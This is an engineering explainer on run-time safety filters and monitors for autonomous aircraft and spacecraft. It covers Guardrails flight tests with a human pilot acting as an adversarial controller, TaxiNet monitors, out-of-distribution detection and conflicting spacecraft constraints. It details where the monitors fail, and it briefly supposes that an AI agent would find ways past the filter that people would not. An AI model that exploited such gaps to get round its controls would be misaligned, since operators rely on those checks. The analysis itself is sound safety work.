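A safety trip protects the aircraft by ending the test. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes Guardrails, a system built to let the aircraft keep flying at a limit. Guardrails adjusts two commands, roll rate and load factor. The paper is by Andrew Singletary, whose company 3Laws makes safety software for robots, and three university researchers.

Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, to whichever side is shorter. Turning round takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and staying level keeps it between an altitude floor and a ceiling. As on the XQ-58A, a level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of 1/cos φ. At speed V, its radius is

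R = V²/(g tan φ)

An aircraft flying at 700 feet per second (about 415 knots) and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of roughly 8,800 feet. If it starts this turn while heading straight at a fence 12,000 feet away, it will come within about 3,200 feet of the fence, ignoring the time it takes to roll. Guardrails uses this predicted closest distance, not the current distance to the fence.

In general, let h(x) be the margin to the nearest limit when the aircraft is in state x. With several limits, h is the smallest of their margins. Let x_b(t) be the state that the model predicts after t seconds of the backup manoeuvre. Then

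h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_b(T)), min h(x_b(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

where T is how far ahead the computer simulates, and h_b is zero or positive once the turn is complete. The second term is the smallest margin on the way, and the first checks that the manoeuvre ends somewhere the aircraft can remain safe. All states with h_I ≥ 0 form the implicit safe set. It is implicit because nobody ever writes down its shape. The computer finds out whether a state belongs to it by simulating the turn, much as Auto GCAS simulates a pull-up.

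Where Auto GCAS switches from one controller to the other, Guardrails mixes their commands:

k = (1 − λ)k_d + λk_b

Here k_d is what the pilot wants, k_b is what the backup manoeuvre requires, and k is what the aircraft receives. The weight λ depends on the margin:

λ = e^(−β·max(0, h_I))

The constant β sets how close to the limit the aircraft must be before the backup begins to have an effect. Suppose β is 0.002 per foot and the aircraft is descending wings-level towards an altitude floor. The pilot pushes for 0.5 g, and the backup commands 2 g to stop the descent.

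| Margin h_I | λ | Load factor the aircraft receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 ft | 0.14 | 0.70 g |
| 500 ft | 0.37 | 1.05 g |
| 100 ft | 0.82 | 1.73 g |

At 1,000 feet the aircraft still follows most of the pilot's push. At about 550 feet the blended command reaches 1 g, and below that the aircraft starts to level off even though the pilot is still pushing. At zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, which is enough to make the implicit safe set forward invariant if the model is correct.

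Blending takes less computation than the optimising filter in the first section, which needs the gradient of its safety function. That gradient is laborious to work out when the function is defined by a simulation, especially with the eight state variables that Guardrails uses. Blending needs only the value of h_I. It also never produces a command that the actuators can't carry out, because a mixture of two commands within their limits is also within their limits.

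But λ depends on where the aircraft is, not on whether the pilot's command is good. An optimising filter leaves a safe command unchanged, whereas Guardrails reduces a sensible 3 g pull to about 2.6 g when the aircraft has a 500-foot margin and the backup command is 2 g. This mattered little in flight because λ fell quickly once the pilot turned away from a limit.

### A pilot on the attack

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the X-62A flew 14 test points in five flights with Guardrails. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted controller and was told to break the limits. All 14 test points counted as successes.

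The altitude test had a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to fly through each in turn, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ was always below 1, so the pilot never lost control entirely. In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it ran parallel to the fence, then resisted about 25 seconds of hard roll commands towards it, with λ close to 1. Later tests combined a fence, an altitude floor and a load-factor range of 0.2 to 4 g. One lasted ten minutes, during which the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits. In another, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees along the fence. The pilot flew away, then came back from the other side while diving for the floor, and the filter kept the aircraft within both limits.

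The load-factor limit did not hold exactly. Guardrails enforced it by limiting commands to between 0.2 g and 4 g. In the model, the actual load factor follows the command with a simple lag, so it never overshoots the command. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and it went beyond the limit by fractions of a g. This posed no danger, because an F-16 can pull far more than 4 g. The test counted as a success, but the guarantee failed because its first premise, that the model is accurate, did not hold.

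Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the command limit, but the three constraints already leave little room for one. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank needs 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g. If engineers capped the command at 3.7 g to keep the real value under 4, the steepest level turn would be about 74 degrees, and an aircraft banked at 75 would slowly sink towards the floor.

The other flaw appeared at the floor. The pilot kept pushing down for about 50 seconds, and the aircraft bobbed gently above the limit. The table shows how this can happen. When the margin is small, the backup dominates and the aircraft rises. As it rises, λ falls, the pilot's push comes through again and the aircraft sinks. Giving the backup more weight near the floor would damp this motion but reduce the pilot's authority, so the team chose to accept the bobbing. Guardrails also began to act rather far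 from the floor, which took away airspace that the pilot could have used safely.

No AI agent flew under Guardrails in these tests. In principle this makes no difference, but a human pilot tests the limits in ways that occur to people and moves the stick at human speed. Have Remy's outside turn suggests that an agent would find other ways, and Guardrails' backup turn assumes that the aircraft is upright when the turn begins. The school has since put another company's agent on the X-62A, in April 2026, and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that the user sets, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

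### Paying for a turn with airspeed

An earlier simulation shows how a filter can satisfy its constraint while driving a quantity it does not protect, in this case airspeed, to an unsafe value. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with Guardrails, tested a filter meant to keep a simulated aircraft behind a fence. The first safety function depended on position and velocity but not on roll angle, so the filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not roll it into a turn. The filter kept the aircraft behind the fence by stopping it in mid-air. The team dismissed this result as infeasible for a real aircraft and designed a second function that let the filter command a roll.

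The filter in that study could control speed, but Guardrails does not, so Singletary and colleagues left the equation for airspeed out of their model. The other equations still use the speed V to determine how fast the aircraft turns and climbs, but no equation in the model changes it. During some of the tests, the real aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team proposes limiting angle of attack and pitch to prevent this but does not explain why it happened.

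One possible cause is the turn itself. This example uses assumed figures and does not reconstruct the flights. The drag that comes from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor. Suppose that in straight and level flight this part is 30 per cent of the total drag, the total drag is an eighth of the aircraft's weight, and the minimum speed is 300 feet per second. In a level turn, the minimum speed rises with the square root of the load factor. The aircraft enters such a turn at 700 feet per second with the throttle fixed.

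| | 60° of bank | 75° of bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load factor, 1/cos φ | 2 g | 3.9 g |
| Drag, compared with straight flight | 1.9 times | 5.2 times |
| Speed lost each second | 4 ft/s | 17 ft/s |
| Minimum speed for the turn | 424 ft/s | 590 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft reaches it | 76 s | 6.5 s |
| Time to turn through 180° | 39 s | 18 s |

The times assume that the first second's loss continues unchanged. At 60 degrees of bank, the aircraft completes the backup turn with speed to spare. At 75 degrees, about a third of the way round, the wing can no longer supply the required 3.9 g, whatever the computer commands, and the aircraft must either sink towards the floor or widen its turn towards the fence. The model would predict neither, because it assumes that the aircraft reaches every commanded load factor after a short lag.

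The fence margin would give no warning either. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so as the aircraft slows from 700 to 590 feet per second, the calculated radius at a 75-degree bank shrinks from about 4,100 feet to 2,900. Guardrails would calculate that the aircraft had more room as the wing approached the point where it could no longer make the turn.

A pilot can prevent all this by adding thrust, and the two people aboard the X-62A could notice the speed falling. Airspeed was therefore left to the crew, like the soft constraints in Have Leash, although the crew member at the controls had orders to try to exceed the other limits.

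The team proposes limits on pitch and angle of attack. The pitch limit is easier to add because the model already includes pitch. It would help because climbing also reduces speed. With the nose 20 degrees up, gravity alone slows the aircraft by 11 feet per second every second. The model sets angle of attack to zero, so engineers would need a model that can predict it before they could add the second limit. That limit would keep the wing away from a stall and from the angles where drag rises most steeply. It would also cap the lift available at low speed, which the backup turn needs, and a filter enforcing the fence, the floor and the angle-of-attack limit might reach a state where it could satisfy only two of the three. Neither proposed limit restricts airspeed directly, so an aircraft could still lose speed with its nose level and at a moderate angle of attack if the throttle is closed.

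A direct remedy would be to add airspeed to the model, give the filter control of the throttle, and require V to stay above a minimum that rises with the load factor. Molnar and colleagues took a partial step towards this in a more detailed simulation of the X-62A, with a neural network flying the aircraft. The simulation monitored limits on speed, angle of attack and other quantities, and stopped if the aircraft violated one, but the filter itself did not enforce them. The team adjusted the filter's settings until the avoidance manoeuvre stayed within all the limits. This shows that the manoeuvre was safe in the scenario they simulated, but not that it would be safe in others.

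On the real aircraft, the safety trips may monitor airspeed and angle of attack, so a trip could still catch a loss of speed that Guardrails did not account for. But a trip disconnects the whole experimental system, including Guardrails. The safety pilot would then take over an aircraft that was slow, perhaps steeply banked, and close to a fence and a floor that no filter was still enforcing.

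## Monitoring a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Guardrails and Auto GCAS both rely on a measured position, so neither can protect an aircraft if that measurement is wrong. In a taxiing demonstration that used technology from Boeing and Collins Aerospace, a neural network estimated the position from camera images. Several monitors determined whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or stop. One of them checked whether the current image resembled the network's training data. Such a check doesn't need a list of hazards, so it might catch some that nobody thought to list.

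The demonstration was part of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and built the monitors around Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

### From a camera image to a steering angle

The network estimates two numbers from each image. The cross-track error p is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error θ is the angle between its nose and the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Each input image has 360 × 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers in total.

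A simple controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ. For a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second with Boeing's experimental network, TaxiNet, *SAVER* (2024) uses the rule

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The further the aircraft is to one side of the centreline, the harder the controller steers it back. Suppose the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is always 2 metres too far to the right. The controller steers until the estimated error is zero, which leaves the aircraft 2 metres to the left of the centreline. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that TaxiNet keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The aircraft therefore violates this requirement while the network reports p = 0, the value for an aircraft exactly on the centreline.

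A range check on the outputs would therefore miss this error. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) also notes that TaxiNet's outputs always lie in the safe range even though the aircraft can leave the taxiway. To detect the error, a monitor needs another source of information about the aircraft's position.

### What the monitors observe

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

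| Monitor | What it observes | How the system uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | Velocity, which it adds up over time to find the cross-track error | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | The centreline, which it finds with conventional edge and pattern detection | Replaces GPS when GPS is missing or less accurate, and resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Acceleration, which it adds up to find the cross-track error | Fills in when the other two estimates are missing |
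| Network confidence | Whether the network's input resembles its training data | Lets the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or stop |

The first three monitors estimate the state of the aircraft, and a selector continually picks the one with the highest confidence. The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

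A component called the contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. It considers both the current position and the place where the aircraft would stop. If the aircraft brakes at a rate a from a speed v without changing direction, its cross-track error when it stops will be

p_stop = p + (v²/2a) sin θ

An aircraft that is 8 metres from the centreline, points 10 degrees outwards and brakes at 1 metre per second squared would stop 10.2 metres from the centreline if it were moving at 5 metres per second. If it must stay within 10 metres, a HALT command would already be slightly late. At half that speed, it would stop at 8.5 metres. Slowing down early therefore gives the network time to improve its estimate and often makes a stop unnecessary. Cofer rightly counts avoiding needless stops among the safety requirements, since a stationary aircraft on a runway is an obstacle to other traffic.

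None of the four monitors checks the network's outputs directly. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, presents such checks for the same task. One limits the size of the estimated cross-track error. Another raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than about ten seconds, so brief glitches don't trigger it. But in ten seconds, an aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second with a 10-degree heading error moves almost 9 metres sideways.

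### Tests with deliberately bad networks

The Collins team deliberately trained networks badly to produce unsafe behaviour. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer shows the first network running without the monitors and then with them. With the monitors active, the system kept the aircraft safe in both cases by slowing or stopping it.

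These runs are good evidence that the parts worked together but weak evidence of reliability, because Cofer does not report how many runs, missed departures or needless stops there were. Both defects also came from a time-of-day mismatch that the team already knew about.

The position monitors didn't need any information about the cause of the deviation. They would have reacted in the same way to snow, faded paint or a programming error, as long as it pushed the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. This is a strength of monitoring the system's state, but it only covers unlisted causes of a listed hazard, in this case leaving the runway. If a fuel truck were parked on the centreline, the GPS monitor would not detect it, because the aircraft's position would still be good until the collision.

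The confidence monitor might react to the truck if the training images contained nothing like it. But in Cofer's account, the monitor helps the aircraft resume normal taxiing after an intervention, and the position estimates trigger the stops. The demonstration therefore did not test whether an unfamiliar image alone should stop the aircraft.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from a proof that engineers completed before the vehicle was used. Such a proof has the form

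A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ A_n ⟹ the vehicle is safe

where each A is an assumption about the vehicle or its surroundings. An ordinary safety monitor checks the conclusion, for example by measuring the distance to an obstacle. An assumption monitor checks the left-hand side. If an assumption fails, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

Their example, from the same DARPA programme, is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof assumes that:

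- A1: the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers.
- A2: it moves as the model predicts.
- A3: its estimate of the distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a set error.
- A4: its estimates of the distance and direction to the pipeline are accurate to within a set error.
- A5: it never misses an obstacle.
- A6: it never reports an obstacle that isn't there.

Murky water, a strong current or a damaged sonar would each violate at least one of these, and the monitor could respond without a list of everything that can go wrong in the sea.

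Requiring all six assumptions at every moment would cause needless alarms. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, it has not missed it, so A5 doesn't matter. If it has detected none, A3 and A6 don't matter. The monitor should therefore require A1, A2, A4 and A5 when there is no detection, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 when there is one. Ruchkin and colleagues explain this correctly in words, but their printed formula swaps A5 and A6. A monitor built from the formula would not check for missed obstacles exactly when the vehicle reports a clear path. The error is easy to correct, but it shows that the logic of an assumption monitor needs as much checking as any other safety-critical specification.

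The assumptions concern true distances, but the vehicle has only its sensors' estimates of them, so each monitor can give only a probability that its assumption holds. If the proof is correct, the vehicle is at least as likely to be safe as all the relevant assumptions are to hold together. If four assumptions each have a 95 per cent probability of holding, the probability that all four hold is at least 80 per cent. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 81 per cent, but that is valid only if the assumptions are independent, and murky water can violate several at once.

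Assumption monitoring also protects only the property that was proved. For example, a proof might show that the taxiing aircraft stays near the centreline as long as the network's estimates are accurate to within a metre. With the fuel truck ahead, the estimates could be perfectly accurate and every assumption could hold, yet the aircraft would follow the centreline into the truck. The monitor would help only if the engineers had also listed a clear runway as an assumption.

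### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A detector of unfamiliar inputs tests a broader assumption, that the current image is like those used to train and test the network. Researchers call images that fail this test out-of-distribution. *Monitizer* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute a value from the input and the network's internal activity, compare it with values from known data, and apply a threshold.

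Suppose that a detector records the activity of two of the network's artificial neurons. On the training images, all taken in the morning, the first averages 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The detector measures how far a new image lies from these averages, in standard deviations:

d = √[((a₁ − 2.0)/0.5)² + ((a₂ − 1.0)/0.2)²]

An image taken at 4 p.m., with a long shadow across the centreline, produces activities of 3.5 and 0.2. The first is 3 standard deviations too high and the second is 4 too low, so d = 5. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags the image without having been designed to recognise shadows.

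The threshold is hard to choose. If the two activities vary independently and follow a normal distribution, about 1.1 per cent of ordinary morning images also exceed 3. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every nine seconds. Raising the threshold to 4 reduces this to about one every five minutes, but the detector raises no alarm for images that score between 3 and 4. Requiring several unfamiliar images in a row would help less than it seems to, because consecutive images look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

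### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

If the network still locates the centreline correctly despite the shadow, stopping the aircraft blocks the runway for no benefit. It is worse if the network gets the centreline wrong and the aircraft keeps moving. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) searched for starting positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. The study found unusually large errors at some combinations of position and heading, and traced them to the camera being on the right wing, where it has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is left of the centreline than when it is to the right. He et al. likewise found that runs starting on the left succeeded more often.

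An image taken from the right of the centreline can show an ordinary runway in ordinary light. A detector might flag it if the training data contained few images from that position, but otherwise the image contains nothing unusual to detect. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contains examples that the network gets wrong.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects wrong predictions. Their experiments on standard datasets showed that very good detection of unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 images are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on 10 of these and on 19 of the 950 familiar ones. A detector that flags all 50 unfamiliar images and nothing else detects unfamiliar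 images perfectly, but it catches only 10 of the network's 29 errors and raises 40 needless alarms.

This criticism is convincing for a network's measured performance, but checking whether an image is familiar can still be useful. Engineers can count wrong predictions only on images for which they know the right answer, and those images are unlikely to include a hazard nobody has listed. With the fuel truck, the estimate of the centreline is right, so a monitor that rejects only wrong estimates would accept the image. A detector of unfamiliar images might flag it. Such a detector would be a reasonable trigger for SLOW, where a false alarm does little harm, but a poor one for HALT.

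### Whether the monitor is simpler than the network

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. If they can't, run-time assurance only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backups. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues explain in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that the monitor must meet the highest assurance level that the whole function requires, even if the complex component may then meet a lower one. A detector that is itself a neural network would have great difficulty meeting that highest level.

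The Collins team built the position monitors from conventional algorithms. It generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that the software matches them. Conventional algorithms are a good choice for the GPS and inertial monitors, which perform simple arithmetic. They are less convincing for computer vision, because an edge detector, like a neural network, can mistake a shadow or a crack for the centreline. The proof covers the selector's logic but not the confidence figures it compares, so the selector can still choose a wrong position if its monitor reports high confidence.

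The three position estimates are also not independent. The vision estimate resets the GPS position, and either one can initialise the inertial estimate, so one bad vision reading could spread to all three. He and colleagues consider dirt or an insect on the camera lens. If the network and the vision monitor share that camera, the dirt or insect could corrupt both, a shared failure like the one near Osan.

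Another approach is to check the network's output against known geometry. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) has a network locate features of the runway in an image and attach an uncertainty to each. It then adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect inconsistent satellite signals. The four corners of a runway, for example, give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation are six unknowns. The two extra measurements allow a consistency check, because a badly misplaced corner will usually not fit a runway of known shape. The check uses ordinary geometry, so engineers can verify it without understanding the network. It cannot detect errors that shift all four corners to where they would appear from a different position.

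### Learning when a pilot should abort

Monitors can also learn where danger begins. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes one for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose handling is only partly known. It warns the pilot to abandon a manoeuvre shortly before the aircraft becomes unsafe. The study used simulated flights, though in principle the monitor could learn from real ones.

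The simulated manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. Each simulated aircraft has slightly different handling, drawn at random from a known range. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Feldman and colleagues ran the simulation until they had 50 unsafe flights, along with some safe ones.

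During a flight, the monitor takes the last three sets of readings, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear model to predict the state y of the aircraft a quarter of a second later. It then computes a score:

s(y) = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²

A low score means that the predicted state looks more like the unsafe flights. The remaining problem is how low the score must be before the monitor alerts the pilot, and the method for setting that threshold is called conformal prediction. The user picks an acceptable miss rate ε. The engineers score each of the N unsafe flights against the others, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at number

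k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For N = 50 and ε = 10 per cent, k is 46. If a new unsafe flight is statistically like the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 51 places among theirs. It lands above the 46th score in only 5 of those places, so the monitor misses at most 5/51, or 9.8 per cent, of unsafe flights. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

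Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of training data and tested it on 500 flights. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit, and the monitor still left most safe flights alone. It outperformed every alternative except one, which predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with a listed constraint, the 0.5 g limit. The learned monitor should have an advantage when nobody can write the constraint down, such as when it depends on a pilot's judgement, but the experiment did not include such a case.

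The monitor's quarter-second warning is also far too short for a person. The alert pilot in the F-16 time budget needed 2.5 seconds to act, ten times as long. The rudder input lasts only two seconds, so a pilot could use a warning of a violation during it only if the warning came before the manoeuvre began. It would be better to send the warning to an automatic system that could act within a quarter of a second.

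The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new flight could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the statistics. A real aircraft that handles differently from all the simulated ones breaks this condition, and so does a pilot who flies a different manoeuvre. Even when the condition holds, the miss rate is an average over many possible aircraft and may not apply to the one a test pilot flies. In the simulation, the same aircraft and inputs always produce the same flight, so if the monitor misses a violation once, it will miss it every time that flight is repeated.

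Guaranteeing a small miss rate also requires many unsafe examples. With 50, the lowest rate the method can usefully guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. A guarantee of one in a thousand requires at least 999. Collecting that many is feasible only in simulation, so the guarantee would depend on the simulator.

### What EASA and the FAA ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. In September 2026 the agency had not yet responded to the public comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. A concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote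 or absent. An aircraft that taxis unsupervised would count as advanced automation.

In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage degraded performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests asking what the system should not be used for, and whether the human's role is realistic when something goes wrong. These questions are sensible, but they cover monitoring over months as well as seconds. An operator could detect a gradual change in its data from monthly records, but that would not help an aircraft that is about to leave the taxiway.

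The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on criteria with each applicant case by case, in documents called issue papers. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats run-time assurance as a research topic and asks how engineers can know that the monitor's model is right, how confident they can be in the backup, and why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. The last question is easy to answer for taxiing, because the backup can stop the aircraft but cannot taxi it, and harder to answer for a backup that could do the whole job.

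Industry standards are also incomplete. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) presented a draft that covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It extends up to assurance level C, for functions whose failure would have "major" effects, and leaves out the "hazardous" and "catastrophic" levels above it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) sets out a safety argument at the catastrophic level for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway, but acknowledges that the approach needs more work to be robust and practical.

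## Adding more constraints to a spacecraft's monitor

The obvious remedy for an unmonitored hazard is to add it to the monitor. The Air Force Research Laboratory has tried this in simulations of small spacecraft that inspect another spacecraft in orbit. In these simulations, a single filter usually enforces every constraint on a long list. But a new constraint can conflict with existing ones, and it causes additional false alarms.

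### Twelve constraints for five spacecraft

Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated five active spacecraft, called deputies, manoeuvring around a passive one, the chief. Each deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms and can push with up to 1 newton along each of three axes. The team wrote twelve constraints:

| Constraint | Limit |
| --- | --- |
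| No collision with the chief | 10 m between centres |
| No collision with another deputy | 10 m between centres |
| Slower flight near the chief | 0.2 m/s, plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance |
| No sensor pointing at the Sun while facing the chief | 30° from the Sun |
| No sensor pointing at the Sun if the deputy turned to face another deputy | 30° from the Sun |
| No straying from the chief | 1,000 m |
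| No drifting into the chief if the thrusters fail | Checked for 500 s |
| No drifting into another deputy if the thrusters fail | Checked for 500 s |
| No violent manoeuvres (three constraints, one per axis) | 1 m/s |
| No excessive fuel use | 20 m/s of total velocity change |

This list includes the hazard that the chaser's monitor in the first section missed, another spacecraft in the way.

An alternative design gives each constraint its own monitor and backup controller. McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) object in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* that this design must favour one constraint when several are about to be violated. The optimisation filter instead selects only thrusts that satisfy all the constraints.

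With five deputies, the filter must choose 15 thrust values that satisfy 70 inequalities, if we leave out fuel and count each pair of deputies once. Doubling the deputies to ten would double the thrust values to 30 but more than triple the inequalities to 215, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of spacecraft. Computing time is not the main obstacle. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, a report on the laboratory's three-year programme, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) found that most versions of the inspection filter ran in under 2 milliseconds on processors suitable for spacecraft.

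Dunlap and colleagues left the fuel limit out of the filter because every correction uses fuel, and a filter that had to save fuel might be unable to brake before a collision. They used a separate latched switch instead, which sends a deputy to a parking orbit around the chief before the deputy's fuel allowance runs out. The deputy needs no fuel there and cannot hit the chief, but the orbit does not satisfy all the other constraints. Enforcing the fuel limit can therefore mean no longer protecting the sensor from the Sun, for example.

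### Two thousand random starts

The team compared centralised control, in which one filter sets the commands for all five deputies, with decentralised control, in which each deputy has its own filter. Each decentralised filter receives the positions and speeds of the other deputies but not their commands. Both arrangements satisfied every constraint in a test where an aggressive controller drove the deputies towards the chief and then tried to send them past the 1,000-metre limit.

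In a larger test, a Monte Carlo analysis, Dunlap and colleagues randomly drew 2,000 sets of starting positions and speeds, replaced any that already broke a constraint, and simulated each for 500 seconds under both centralised and decentralised control. A run failed if any deputy broke a constraint or if a filter found no permitted command. No runs failed under centralised control, while 181 failed under decentralised control, a success rate of 90.95 per cent.

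Centralised control had no failures in 2,000 runs, so its true failure rate is below about 0.15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for starting conditions drawn the same way. But the primary controller gave no commands in these runs, so they did not test the filter against a controller pushing it towards its limits. The runs also covered only about a twelfth of an orbit.

All the decentralised failures involved the constraint on pointing at the Sun while facing another deputy. Its formula assumes that a deputy can use full thrust to stay out of the forbidden zone. A deputy that must satisfy a conflicting constraint at the same time may not have full thrust available. The other deputies' filters have no information about this conflict, so they do not adjust their own commands to compensate, and the deputy eventually violates the constraint. A central filter can adjust all five deputies'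 commands before that happens.

Dunlap and colleagues suggest changing how early the filter begins to intervene, or relaxing or removing the Sun constraint when necessary. When they removed the constraint and repeated the 2,000 runs, decentralised control succeeded every time, but the filter was monitoring one hazard fewer. Removing it may be worthwhile here, since the constraint concerns where a sensor would point if a deputy turned to look at a neighbour, and the deputy could avoid turning.

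### A deputy caught between two others

A simpler conflict shows how two constraints can each be satisfiable alone but together leave no permitted command. Suppose three deputies can move only along one line. M, in the middle, is at rest, while L approaches from the left and R from the right, each at 0.4 metres per second. All three can accelerate at up to 0.08 metres per second squared, about the same as the study's spacecraft. Each gap is 10.5 metres, half a metre more than the minimum.

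The study's formula for two deputies assumes that both will use full thrust to move apart. With v as the closing speed and a as the maximum acceleration, the spare distance they need is

v²/4a = 0.4²/(4 × 0.08) = 0.5 metres

Both pairs have exactly that much. If u is M's acceleration to the right, the two constraints require:

- to stay clear of L, u ≥ 0.08
- to stay clear of R, u ≤ −0.08

M can satisfy either constraint, but no value of u satisfies both. Centralised control cannot help at this point, because L and R would each need v²/2a, or 1 metre, to stop without M's help. It could have helped earlier by braking L and R while each still had a metre in which to stop. In orbit, the deputies could also move sideways, so such conflicts should be rarer than on a line.

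*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives conditions under which a command satisfying every constraint always exists. One condition is that the constraints act on the command in independent directions. M's two constraints don't meet it because they act along the same line.

### What each remedy gives up

One remedy is a smaller safe set. If engineers assumed that M would give no help, the formula would require 1 metre of spare distance instead of 0.5, and L and R could always stop in time. The spacecraft would have less room to manoeuvre, because every pair would have to keep the larger distance even with no third deputy nearby. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) generalises this idea. Engineers design each constraint separately but assume that less thrust is available than the spacecraft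 has. Even then, an optimising filter may reach points where it finds no solution.

In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) recover some of the lost room with a filter that starts from a small set of states verified as safe. The filter lets the spacecraft leave this set as long as it predicts that the backup controller can bring the spacecraft back safely despite any disturbance within a stated range. The researchers tested the filter on a hardware platform while a person gave potentially unsafe commands with a joystick. However, it enforces only one constraint, on the direction in which the spacecraft points.

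Another remedy is to let some constraints give way. McQuinn and colleagues add a slack variable δ_i to a constraint and a penalty p_i for using it. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + Σ p_i δ_i²

subject to L_f h_i(x) + L_g h_i(x) u + α(h_i(x)) ≥ δ_i for every i

A negative slack variable δ_i relaxes constraint i. The penalty for this is very large, for example 10¹², so the filter relaxes a constraint only when it cannot satisfy all of them. Constraints without a slack variable have priority because the filter cannot relax them.

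The team applied this to the attitude of a single spacecraft, with six constraints on pointing, temperature, battery charge and rotation. They put the slack variable on the communication constraint, which allowed the spacecraft to violate it, because the spacecraft needs to face a ground station only at certain times. In one simulation, the antenna turned too far from the Earth. When they moved the slack variable to the Sun constraint and reran the simulation from the same starting conditions, the spacecraft kept its antenna within the limit but pointed its sensor too close to the Sun.

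Of 5,000 runs from random starts, 98.32 per cent succeeded, but the team never counted the communication constraint as violated. The sensor came too close to the Sun in 43 of the 84 failed runs. When the filter found no solution, the simulation passed on the primary controller's command unchanged, so a conflict between two constraints could remove protection for all six. A real spacecraft would need a safer response, such as switching to a verified backup controller.

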